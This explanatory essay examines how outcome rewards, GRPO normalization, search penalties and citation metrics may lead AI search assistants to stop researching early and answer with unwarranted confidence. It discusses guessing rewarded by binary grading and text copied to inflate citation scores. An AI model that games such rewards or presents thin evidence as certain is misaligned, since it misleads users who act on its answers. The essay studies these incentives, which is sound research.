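# Training incentives that reward shallow research and premature confidence in AI assistants

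## What shallow research is and how it might arise

Many AI assistants search the web before they answer a question. The language model that writes the assistant's text composes a query, reads the results, and then either searches further or replies. Research is shallow when the assistant reads a few pages and then gives one confident answer, without looking for independent confirmation or mentioning that sources disagree. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and to write its report after a single pass. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) lists premature stopping among three recurring failures of simple research systems built from several agents. Shallow research can do real damage because people tend to act on such a system's conclusion without rereading the sources, as *DRNOISE* (2026)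 points out. Its cause is disputed, and some suspect that developers train their assistants in ways that reward it.

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant when a bridge opened. Eight websites, all copying one another, give the year as 1931, but the county's own record gives 1933. The assistant runs one search, reads two of the eight websites and answers 1931. The county record is the primary source, meaning the original record or document that settles the question. The websites are echoes, meaning pages that repeat a claim made elsewhere and add no evidence. Two echoes are not corroboration, which is support from sources that did not take the claim from one another.

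*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns that last idea into a test. The test traces each claim back through the documents it came from to its roots, which are documents with no ancestors. Two claims count as independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they have no root in common. The eight bridge websites share a root, so they count as one source. A reporter's account from the opening day would count as another. A page whose origins nobody can trace may have no acceptable root, in which case it can't corroborate anything. This would probably rule out a good part of the web.

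### How a search agent works

A search agent is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and decides when to answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that many later experiments reuse. Its instructions tell the model to reason whenever it receives new information and, if it lacks some piece of knowledge, to write a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, software outside the model sends the query to a search engine and pastes the top results into the running text, and the model continues writing from there. The run ends when the model writes an answer between a different pair of markers or uses up a fixed number of actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that the last action was wrong, and the model tries again.

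An ordinary turn therefore consists of reasoning, a query and the evidence that comes back, while the last turn consists of reasoning and an answer. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme to label runs step by step. The full record of a run is called its trajectory. No step in the loop checks the quality of the evidence. At each turn, the model can continue the text with either another query or a final answer, and training strongly influences which is more likely.

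Commercial assistants use richer versions. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes a quick lookup, in which the model passes along the top results without planning, from agentic search, in which a reasoning model analyses the results and decides whether to keep searching. A third option, deep research, is more specialized. Developers using agentic search can raise or lower the model's reasoning level, an effort setting that changes both the depth of the search and the waiting time. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, the agent can run a search, open a page or look for text within a page, and the company charges for each search.

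### Two kinds of training

Preference training moves a model towards answers that people, or a model imitating people, pick in comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each comparison as a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Classically, developers first train a second model, the reward model, on many such comparisons until it can score any answer, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Li and colleagues consider this method short-sighted for research tasks. A rater's preference for one passage over another doesn't show which earlier query, whether made or omitted, led to a wrong conclusion.

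Outcome-based reinforcement learning can work without human raters. Trainers supply a question, a reference answer and a grading rule, and the model attempts the question repeatedly. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. Jin and colleagues used exact match, which gives 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. When the task is to write a report, no single string is correct, so trainers can instead use a rubric reward, in which another language model grades the report against a checklist of what a good one should contain.

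A grade alone does not tell the training algorithm how strongly to encourage an attempt, since a 1 on an easy question means little. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore samples a group of trajectories for the same question and compares each reward with the rest. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, give the formula:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

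$R_j$ is the reward of trajectory $j$, $A_j$ is its advantage, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the reference answer to the bridge question is 1933, and three of eight trajectories end with 1933 and the other five with 1931. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct trajectory has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The algorithm then makes the model's text in the correct trajectories more probable and its text in the wrong ones less probable, within limits on the size of a single update. Jin and colleagues exclude the retrieved passages from this step because the model did not write them.

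The advantage applies to the whole trajectory, so a run that found the county record after five queries and a run that guessed 1933 after one query both receive +1.29. The comparison also depends on variety within the group. If all eight trajectories answer 1931, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) faced a related difficulty in *EchoSpec*. Their starting models rarely searched past the copies that filled the first page of results, so reinforcement learning had few examples of the better behaviour to encourage. They therefore taught that behaviour by demonstration before using reinforcement learning.

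### What an observer can see

An observer who has a trajectory can look for three signs of shallow research. One is under-search, or answering before the evidence is sufficient. (Over-search is continuing to search after it is.) Shao and colleagues measure something close to this. They check at each turn whether the evidence is clear and sufficient to answer the question, and they call an agent overconfident if it answers without ever having had evidence that was both. The overconfidence rate was 63.1% for a model without search training and 35.3% for agents trained with reinforcement learning, which counts against the idea that such training simply makes research shallower.

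*MetaRAG* (2026) sensibly does not count it as under-search when the evidence already supports the correct answer and the agent misreads it, since that is a reasoning error. Definitions vary between papers. *Search Wisely* (2025), for instance, defines over-search as retrieving information the model already has from training, regardless of the evidence gathered so far.

The number of searches an agent runs is, by itself, weak evidence of whether its research was shallow. If an agent's first query returns the county record it needs, it can reasonably stop there. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that appeared to have learned, through reinforcement learning, to stop when further queries added little. In another run, the same agent stopped after 13 queries without giving an answer, apparently because the question required difficult arithmetic.

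Another sign is a claim that rests on one source or on others that merely repeat it. An assistant that opened all eight bridge websites would have read four times as much and ended up with the same evidence, a situation that *Stored Is Not Supported* calls false corroboration. However, a single source can be enough if it is the primary one.

The remaining sign is that the agent doesn't mention disagreement it found in its own search. The bridge trajectory does not show this sign, because the assistant never saw the year 1933. It would show it if the county record had appeared in the search results and the assistant had still answered 1931 without mentioning the record. It would also show it if the assistant had answered 1933 without mentioning the eight websites, though this would have harmed the user less. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should instead link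 each key claim to its evidence and point out contradictions.

Premature confidence accompanies shallow research. An agent that lacks enough evidence can abstain, meaning decline to answer, or it can answer and express doubt. A prematurely confident agent does neither. Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. An assistant that states every date with certainty and gets a third of them wrong is poorly calibrated, no matter how many pages it reads.

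A short answer does not necessarily mean the research was shallow. *Search-R1* instructs the model to answer without detailed explanation but lets it search as many times as it likes, so a one-word reply may follow a thorough search. An assistant can also write nine hundred fluent words on the history of the bridge using only two websites that repeat a claim made elsewhere. A short answer can still disclose that sources disagree. For example, "1933, according to the county record; many websites give 1931" shows none of the three signs.

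### Three explanations and a rival

Shallow research may be an unintended side effect of training that bases the reward on the final answer. A quick search often produces the same answer as a careful one, so such training would do little to build the habit of checking. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training questions never require an agent to distinguish repetition from evidence, and that exact-match scoring rewards it for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. An assistant trained this way would treat the bridge question like any other and take the year from the top of the results.

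The company may instead have chosen shallow research, because searches cost money and long ones keep users waiting. It can set a low default effort, cap the number of searches or instruct the assistant to be quick, even if the model itself has no bad habit. In the bridge example, the assistant would read only two pages because the company had decided that this kind of question doesn't justify reading more.

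The broadest explanation is effort minimization, in which the model has learned a general tendency to choose whatever takes less work, even on tasks where training didn't reward doing so. The assistant would then stop after two websites for the same reason it might skip the tests in a programming job. Short trajectories alone don't establish this tendency, and the explanation leaves open what "effort" could mean for a model.

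A competing explanation to the previous three is that the model cannot judge when it has enough evidence. Researchers distinguish capability, what a model can do when someone gets it to try, from propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. The previous three explanations largely assume that the assistant has the capability but does not use it, whereas in this one the capability is missing. *DoGBench* (2026) raises the possibility that deciding when to stop investigating is a separate and difficult skill, and cites work in which models fell back on crude rules such as the number of turns. An agent without this skill would sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late, and there is some sign of that. In the experiments of *SAAS* (2026), an agent trained with an outcome reward relied increasingly on search and kept issuing queries after it had sufficient evidence. This finding also counts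 against the view that outcome rewards always shorten a search.

*DRNOISE* provides evidence against the rival explanation. It planted one plausible document with a wrong answer in a collection that still held all the true records. Agents that had solved a task without the planted document often adopted its answer once it was there. *DRNOISE* interprets this as a gap between what agents can do and what they do in practice. That interpretation is reasonable but incomplete, because solving a task when no shortcut exists shows only that an agent can assemble an answer from records. It doesn't show that the agent can recognize a shortcut as insufficient, which is the ability in question. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) suggests that this ability has two parts, judging search results and acting on those judgements. Its agents judged their results, but the judgements rarely determined whether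 they stopped searching.

The explanations also overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a training method whose reward is the quality of the final answer minus penalties for the amount of text processed and the time taken. A company that adopts a length penalty is making a decision about cost, but the penalty works through training, and the resulting habit may persist even when a user would gladly wait. If the habit also appears in tasks where no penalty ever applied, it has become effort minimization, which is still a product of training but extends to more tasks than an ordinary side effect. One term in a reward function could therefore make all three explanations true of the same assistant.

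Inability to research thoroughly is also hard to separate from the effects of training. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary training material never rewards an agent for continuing past sources that repeat the same claim until it reaches the primary source. A model that has never had to distinguish eight sources repeating one claim from eight independent sources may be unable to do so, and its developers' choice of training questions would then be part of the reason.

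## When the reward arithmetic favours stopping early

An outcome reward sets what each possible ending of a run is worth, so arithmetic can show which behaviour would earn the most. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −λ and abstention earns 0. An agent whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to earn

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

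by answering. Abstention earns 0, so answering is better only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Yang and colleagues prove this rule for their training reward. If λ is 1, the agent should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose the assistant in the bridge example has read two of the copied websites, and answers based on such evidence are right 40% of the time. It should abstain if λ is 1 but answer if λ is 0.1, which lowers the threshold to about 9%.

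Under exact match, λ is 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that abstaining is never the best response under a grader that gives only 0 or 1 and always gives abstention 0, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. The paper's main target is the tests developers use to compare models, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade this way. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule, because setting λ to $t/(1-t)$ makes $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ equal to $t$. A threshold of 0.9, for example, requires a penalty of 9.

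Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the problem, since binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. This explains premature confidence better than it explains shallow research. They compare guessing with abstaining after the search ends, so an agent that had read fifty pages could still have the same incentive to guess.

Exact-match scoring also discourages hedging. If the reference answer is "1933", an assistant that gives only "1933" as its final answer scores 1, but one that writes "1933, according to the county record; many websites give 1931" scores 0 because the text doesn't match. The assistant can discuss the disagreement elsewhere in its output, but that doesn't raise its score.

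### The value of one more search

Instead of answering or abstaining, the agent can search again. Let each search cost $c$, and let the chance of a right answer be $p_0$ now and $p_1$ after one more search. Answering now earns $p_0(1+\lambda)-\lambda$ on average, and searching first earns $p_1(1+\lambda)-\lambda-c$. The search therefore pays only if

$$(1+\lambda)(p_1 - p_0) > c$$

Suppose one more search would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, but 0.15 is deducted from the reward for searching. If λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 0, answering now earns 0.70 on average and searching first earns 0.65, so the agent should stop. If λ is 1, answering now earns 0.40 and searching first earns 0.45, so it should search. The penalty makes searching more valuable because replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains a point and also avoids the penalty.

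The inequality assumes that the agent will answer either way, which can understate what a search is worth. Suppose λ is 1 and the search is equally likely to leave the agent 95% or 45% sure. Its average chance of being right is still 70%, so by the inequality the search is worth nothing. But if the agent abstains when it is only 45% sure, it earns 0.90 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.45, compared with 0.40 for answering at once. Under exact match this benefit disappears, because abstaining never beats guessing.

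The inequality also covers only the next search. In the bridge example, the next two queries might return more copies, and only a third might find the county record. If the three searches together raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.95, they add 0.55 to the expected reward under exact match and incur 0.45 in penalties at the same rate per search. The full sequence therefore raises the net reward, but an agent that judged each query by its immediate gain would never run the first one.

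Some developers discount the reward instead of subtracting a penalty for each search. If every extra step multiplies the reward for a right answer by γ, a number below 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing, then the expected reward is 0.70 for answering now and 0.80γ for searching first. Searching gives the higher expected reward only if γ exceeds 0.875.

### When searching is free

If $c$ is 0 and there is no discount, any search that improves accuracy raises the expected reward, so an outcome reward gives the agent no reason to stop early. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *CARE-PO*, writing that rewarding only final correctness makes extra exploration rational. In *To Search or Not to Search*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that training focused on the outcome encourages repeated searching as long as the agent eventually solves the task. They found that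 accuracy gains on a set of multi-step questions shrank markedly after about three rounds of search. In that case, even a modest penalty per search would lead the agent to stop after a few rounds instead of continuing until the gains ran out.

This complicates the claim by Yang and colleagues that exact match rewards an agent for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. Exact match gives the same reward for a right answer however many searches came before it. Their explanation therefore needs something else that makes further searching useless or counterproductive, and that may be the training questions. If the first retrieved page is right 97% of the time, another search can raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. *SAAS* notes that superfluous searches can also bring in passages that distract from the right answer. Stopping after one page can therefore be the best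 policy on such questions, even though another search would help far more on the bridge question.

A hard limit on the length of a run can also favour stopping early. Suppose another search carries no penalty and would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, but there is a 15% chance that the run will hit its limit before the agent answers. Searching first then gives an expected reward of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for answering at once. One such limit is the amount of text a model can process at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a report on a commercial research agent, explains that a simple agent can exceed this limit within ten rounds. The company gave its agent a way to discard unneeded documents, and in an early comparison, a model trained with this feature used 30% more rounds and performed better.

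Developers can also discourage early stopping through their choice of training questions. Moonshot AI filtered out trivial questions and built tasks that the agent could not solve without particular tools, or could solve only much less efficiently. Two companies using the same outcome reward could therefore train quite different search habits.

### Prices in published training recipes

The same report from Moonshot AI contains a discount. The reward for step $i$ of a correct trajectory with $T$ steps is

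$$r \times \gamma^{T-i}$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward. The final step keeps the full reward, and earlier steps earn less the further they are from the end. The company's stated aim is shorter, more efficient exploration.

The calculation with 0.875 applies at each decision in this scheme. If the agent answers now, the reward for that step isn't discounted, but if it searches once first, the reward for the step where it chose to search is multiplied by γ. The pressure to stop early depends on γ, and the company says only that γ is between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the first step of a correct 23-step run would keep about 80% of the reward, while at 0.875 it would keep about 5%. The agent averages 23 reasoning steps per task, so the discount doesn't prevent long research.

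Most other published penalties come from academic work on tool calls, such as searches, running code and opening files, and are usually meant to reduce waste. Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs on a benchmark of long tasks and found that 82.8% contained at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with another without breaking the chain of evidence. However, they count rechecking a confirmed result as a call that adds nothing. That check may well be wasteful on a benchmark with clean sources, but on the open web it may be how an agent discovers that the confirming source only repeated the first one.

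Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, build a similar assumption into their objective:

$$\arg\min_{\tau}\ \mathrm{Cost}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{M}(q,\tau) = \hat{a}$$

One training method aims to have the model answer correctly with the fewest tool calls. It scales the reward for a correct answer by a coefficient that reflects how efficiently the model used its tools. The method reduced tool calls by up to 73.1% with comparable accuracy, but this result gives little indication of how well the answers were corroborated. Its objective treats any search beyond the minimum needed for the right answer as excess, including one that would show the answer to be well supported.

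*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently* defines a related measure, tool productivity, as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. This measure can favour an agent that searches less, even if it gets fewer answers right. On ten questions, an agent that searches once per question and gets seven right scores 0.70, while one that searches twice per question and gets eight right scores 0.40.

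Some recipes allow a number of free calls before charging. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, subtracts

$$\mu \max(0, n-\tau)$$

from the reward, where $n$ is the number of calls, μ is 0.05 and τ is 6. (This τ is a number of calls, not a trajectory.) The first six calls are free and each later one costs 0.05, so under exact match a seventh call would have to raise accuracy by more than five percentage points. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which covers tools more generally, instead adds the term

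$$-\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0, n_{\mathrm{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

where $B$ is an allowance that grows with the complexity of the task and α sets the strength of the penalty. An extra call therefore costs less on a complex task. The penalty counteracts another part of the same reward, which gives credit for making the expected calls and so encourages the model to make many calls in the hope of matching them.

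*SAAS* prices searches specifically. If the model can answer a question reliably without searching, a correct trajectory with $N$ searches loses $\alpha N$. If the question requires searching, it loses

$$\alpha \max(0, N - N_{\min})$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct trajectory sampled for that question. Wrong answers incur no search charge. This design aims to discourage only redundant searches, but a lucky guess can set the standard. Suppose that, in the group of eight trajectories for the bridge question, one guesses 1933 after a single query, two find the county record after five queries, and five answer 1931. With α at 0.1, the guess earns 1, the two careful runs earn 0.6 each and the others earn 0. After GRPO's normalization, the guess has an advantage of about +1.94 and the careful runs about +0.87. Without the search charge, all three would have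 had +1.29.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a separate efficiency reward, $\exp(-\alpha|N_{\mathrm{call}} - N_{\mathrm{optimal}}|)$, and also takes $N_{\mathrm{optimal}}$ from the shortest successful run. It lowers $N_{\mathrm{optimal}}$ if training later finds a shorter successful run. One lucky guess could therefore reduce the number of calls that earns the full efficiency reward in later attempts at the same question.

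Ye and colleagues object to standards taken from the model's own runs because they shift as the model changes. They set a budget for each task before training begins. With some symbols changed to avoid clashes, their reward is

$$R = \left[y + (1-y)\,b\,K\right]\left[1 + 0.5\tanh\!\left(g(1-u)\right)\right], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1-K)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the number of calls, with repeated calls counted twice, and $B$ is the budget. $K$ is the share of a checklist of necessary evidence that the run gathered. The number $b$ sets how much credit a failed run gets for its evidence, and $g$ controls how sharply the reward falls as calls accumulate.

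The evidence term partly corrects the problem with lucky guesses. With $g = 1$, a right answer with all the evidence and half the budget earns about 1.23, while a right guess with no calls earns 1. But a run that gathers all the evidence at twice the budget earns about 0.62, less than the guess. During training, the penalty for each call also varies with a low or high effort tag in the prompt, so users can later choose between two levels of searching.

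A reward can also favour thorough research directly. Yang and colleagues reduce the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.25 if the agent never retrieved the primary source. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being right whether or not it finds that source. With their penalty of 0.1 for errors, finding the source raises its expected reward from 0.18 to 0.78. They also add a bonus of up to 0.45 for reaching the primary source and the pages that lead to it. This bonus has the opposite effect of a penalty for searching, and because it doesn't depend on the final answer, it doesn't change the choice between answering and abstaining.

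These recipes show that developers sometimes penalise effort when training agents, but not that every commercial assistant is trained this way. The academic examples are mostly meant to reduce excessive searching, but too large a penalty can lead to too little. *SAAS* reports that a fixed penalty reduced both searching and accuracy, and Ye and colleagues saw one of their comparison models drift towards making no tool calls at all.

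### How normalization can cancel a penalty

The value of λ that developers write into a reward may not survive GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Consider a group of $G$ trajectories in which nobody finds the right answer, $k$ abstain and earn 0, and the remaining $G-k$ answer wrongly and earn −λ. Yang and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation as

$$\mathrm{mean} = -\frac{\lambda(G-k)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{std} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

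Both are proportional to λ, so λ cancels in the division. The advantages are

$$A_{\mathrm{abstain}} = +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\mathrm{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

If two of eight trajectories abstain on the bridge question and six answer 1931, each abstention has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. A developer who chooses 0.1 wants the agent to answer even when it is only 10% sure, but in these groups training reinforces abstention as strongly as it would under a severe penalty. When Yang and colleagues trained with λ at 0.1 and this normalization, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 steps.

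The cancellation happens in any group with only two distinct rewards, including one that contains only right and wrong answers. If all three outcomes occur, λ still affects the advantages. In a group of three right answers, two abstentions and three wrong answers, abstention has an advantage of −0.77 when λ is 0 and exactly 0 when λ is 1.

The same algebra applies to a penalty $c$ on each search. Suppose all eight runs answer correctly, four after one search and four after two. Without the penalty, their rewards would be equal and the group would provide no learning signal. With it, the rewards differ by $c$, and normalization gives the shorter runs an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, whether $c$ is 0.1 or 0.001 (so long as it is much larger than the tiny constant in GRPO's formula). Even a very small penalty can therefore push the model strongly towards fewer searches on easy questions,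 where every run succeeds.

Developers can avoid the cancellation by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Yang and colleagues do. In the bridge group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, an abstention then has an advantage of 0.075 when λ is 0.1 and 0.75 when λ is 1, so the size of the penalty matters again. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies dividing by the standard deviation as the difference between GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO. An outsider therefore can't tell from the reward formula alone how strongly training discourages searching or guessing.

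Normalization can also make the reward for one outcome affect others. *TIAR* (2026) considers a scheme that gives a larger reward for abstaining on hard questions. This raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of the correct answers in the group. In a test, the scheme reduced accuracy by 0.76% compared with fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, while improving a measure of abstention by 0.15%. These changes are small, but they show how encouraging honest abstention can weaken the incentive to find the answer.

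### From the best policy to a trained model

All these calculations identify the behaviour that would earn the most reward, but a finite training run may not find it. Yang and colleagues say that their threshold describes the best choice for a given set of retrieved passages and doesn't guarantee that the trained model will have accurate confidence. The rule requires the agent to act on $p$, its chance of being right. A model that treats eight copies as eight independent sources may act as if $p$ were 0.95 when it is 0.40. It would then answer too soon even if the reward included a sensible penalty for wrong answers and no penalty for searching.

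The model also has to try the better behaviour before training can reinforce it. If only one trajectory in a thousand reaches the county record, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one. Ye and colleagues address a version of this problem by adding a previously recorded successful run to every group, so the model has something to learn from when its own attempts fail.

An agent can stop early even when searching would earn more reward, because its training never found the better policy. It can also keep searching despite a penalty for doing so, if the penalty is small or training ended before the model adapted to it. The arithmetic can show that an outcome reward alone does not make early stopping optimal, but only training experiments can show what a particular reward does to a particular model.

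## What citation scores pay for

Exact match scoring ignores where an answer came from. Developers can also score an agent's citations, which link the claims in its answer to pages meant to support them. This should encourage more research, because an agent has to find a page before it can cite it. But most published formulas measure only support, meaning whether the cited text backs the claim, and do not test for corroboration.

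Citation scoring began with human raters. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned to back their answers with quotations, and raters judged the results. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that human evaluation is expensive and hard to reproduce. They built ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically, and later researchers adopted its measures. For example, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses them to evaluate models trained with rewards to cite sources.

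### How the formulas measure support

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as a statement and allows it up to three citations, each to a passage of 100 words. A separate language model judges whether a text is enough to establish a statement. Let $\phi(X, s)$ be 1 if text $X$ establishes statement $s$ and 0 if it does not, and let $C$ be the passages cited for $s$. Citation recall is 1 if there is at least one citation and

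$$\phi(\mathrm{concat}(C), s) = 1$$

where concat joins the passages into one text. Otherwise it is 0. Joining them makes sense when a statement needs several passages. If one passage says that the bridge opened in the year the mill burned down, and another dates the fire to 1933, neither establishes the opening year but the two together do.

Citation precision detects irrelevant citations. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it can't establish the statement alone and the other citations can do so without it:

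$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}), s) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if the statement has full recall and the citation isn't irrelevant. An answer that cites the county record and a page about the bridge's paintwork therefore has a recall of 1 and an average precision of 0.5.

Suppose there are three answers to the bridge question. The first gives 1933 and cites only the county record. The second gives 1933 and cites three independent sources: the county record, the reporter's account from the opening day and the builder's diary. The third gives 1931 and cites three of the eight copied websites. All three answers have perfect citation recall and precision, because every cited passage fully supports the year given. The wrong year would lower ALCE's separate correctness score, but its citation scores are the same for three copies as for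 three independent sources.

Gao and colleagues chose not to penalize redundant citations in their benchmark, ALCE. They reason that human writers often cite extra sources to make a claim more credible, and that readers may welcome this in medical advice, for example. This reasoning is sound for independent sources, such as a record, a report and a diary, but not for copies, which add no credibility. ALCE gives no extra credit for additional sources in either case.

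Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each of a set of ambiguous factual questions and kept the answer with the highest citation recall. Average recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while correctness barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%. Training on such a score also favours high-scoring answers, so it might likewise improve the match between claims and citations without making the answers more accurate.

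Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, built a similar measure into the training of an agent that writes long research reports. A language model acts as judge and compares each claim with all the snippets cited for it, joined together. Recall $r$ is 1 if the joined text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision $p$ is 1 if the joined text is relevant to the claim and 0 otherwise. If a claim has no citation, $p$ is 1, and $r$ is 1 only if the judge decides that the claim doesn't need one. Each claim then scores

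$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

or 0 if both $r$ and $p$ are 0. The citation reward for the whole answer is

$$0.6\,\bar{f} + 0.4\,R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average over all claims and $R_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ is the share of cited identifiers that match a stored snippet.

All three bridge answers earn the full reward of 1. For an answer with a single claim that needs a citation, the reward is 0 with no citation, 0.4 with a valid citation to an unrelated snippet, 0.8 with partial support and 1 with one fully supporting snippet. Further snippets can't raise the reward, and they are unlikely to lower it because the judge assesses precision on the snippets' joined text. If the agent cited the county record and two snippets about paintwork, ALCE's precision would fall to one third, but DR Tulu's judge would probably still rate the joined text as relevant.

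The reward also doesn't depend on whether an answer mentions that sources disagree. An answer that reports both 1933 from the record and 1931 from the websites, with a citation for each, earns 1, and so does an answer that leaves out the websites. This is still better than exact match, which discourages mentioning the second date.

Under these formulas, finding the first page that supports a claim earns a citation reward as well as any reward for improved accuracy. Another search that only confirms the claim earns no further citation reward, so even a small penalty per search can make it reduce the total reward. This kind of citation reward therefore discourages answering from memory, but does little to discourage stopping at the first page that states an answer.

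Other parts of DR Tulu's training might compensate. The agent earns a search reward equal to its number of queries divided by three, capped at 1. This could encourage it to make the third query that finds the county record, though three versions of the same query would earn just as much. GPT-5 wrote most of the demonstrations for the agent's initial training, under instructions to search at least four times and to say when sources disagree. During reinforcement learning, another model compares the agent's attempts and keeps adding criteria to the rubric. In principle, these could require independent sources. Shao and colleagues instead describe a new criterion that penalizes the agent for copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision.

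Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, follow the same general design and publish the weight of each reward component. The rubric counts for half of the reward, format and citations for a fifth each, and search for a tenth. The rubric's factual criteria test whether the report states information found in particular documents, so they mostly reward covering more points and do not appear to require confirming any point twice.

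### Better sources and single targets

A citation can support a claim and still be a poor choice. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object in *CiteEval* that ALCE-style recall gives full marks to any cited text that supports the statement, even if the system retrieved a more reliable source and didn't cite it. In their example, a statement about inertia cites a science-fiction film script when a physics book would have been better.

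Annotators read all ten passages retrieved for a question and edited the citations in the answer. They could delete a citation as misleading, substandard or redundant, or add one for evidence, refinement or credibility. They then rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5. They left 67.8% of citations unchanged, and the most common change was adding missing evidence, at 11.3%.

Under these rules, an annotator could treat the same relevant source as redundant or useful. They might delete the reporter's account because the county record already settles the year, or add it to make the date more credible. Additions for credibility made up 6.7% of the annotations and deletions for redundancy 4.5%, so the annotators did not simply prefer shorter lists of sources. However, the film script example suggests that adding credibility may often mean citing a better source, not necessarily an independent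 one.

An automated version of this method correlated at 0.73 with the annotators' ratings of individual statements, compared with 0.41 for a version of ALCE's recall. The annotators followed Xu and colleagues' guidelines, which somewhat favours their method, but the result still suggests that people who think carefully about citations want them to do more than support a statement.

At the other extreme, the reward in *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) accepts only one source. The model receives a passage from a scientific paper with its citation removed. It can take up to five actions, such as searching a scholarly index or inspecting a paper, and must select one paper. It earns 1 if this is the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. Training raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8%.

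Suppose a historian's book cites the county record for the date the bridge opened. An agent that found the reporter's account instead would get no reward, even though the account supports the same date. The training data also include only passages with a single citation, which excludes claims that an author backed with several papers. Choi and colleagues present the task as one stage of attribution and leave other valid citations to a later stage, so the narrow target is reasonable for their purpose. But it would work poorly as the only reward for a research assistant, because the agent would have no reason to look for a second source after finding the expected one.

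### Whether a chain of evidence is corroboration

Some questions need several facts in sequence, and a reward can require evidence for each. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, propose citation-aware rubric rewards for such questions. One example would be "When did the bridge designed by the builder of the town's lighthouse open?" A language model first splits the question into single facts: who built the lighthouse, which bridge that person designed, and what year the bridge opened.

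A fact counts only if it passes three checks. The final response must name the people and things involved, the cited pages must support the fact, and other supported facts must connect it to the answer. The last check prevents an agent from earning credit for a well-sourced fact about an unrelated lighthouse. The rubric reward $R_r$ is the share of facts that pass, and the total is

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_o + \alpha R_o \hat{R}_r$$

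where $R_o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, α is 0.3, and $\hat{R}_r$ is $R_r$ divided by the highest value in the group of trajectories. If one trajectory establishes all three facts and another reaches the right year with only one of them, they earn 1 and 0.8. But if no trajectory in the group establishes more than one fact, a right answer with one fact earns the full 1.

This reward encourages broader research. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require hard searching, the larger of two agents scored 24.8% after training with it and 18.9% after training on the outcome alone. Both versions were allowed twice as much text as in training. The same model had scored 20.5% before any reinforcement learning, so outcome-only training slightly lowered its score with the higher text limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of outcome rewards to shortcuts, where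 an agent follows a few of the clues in a question and ignores the rest.

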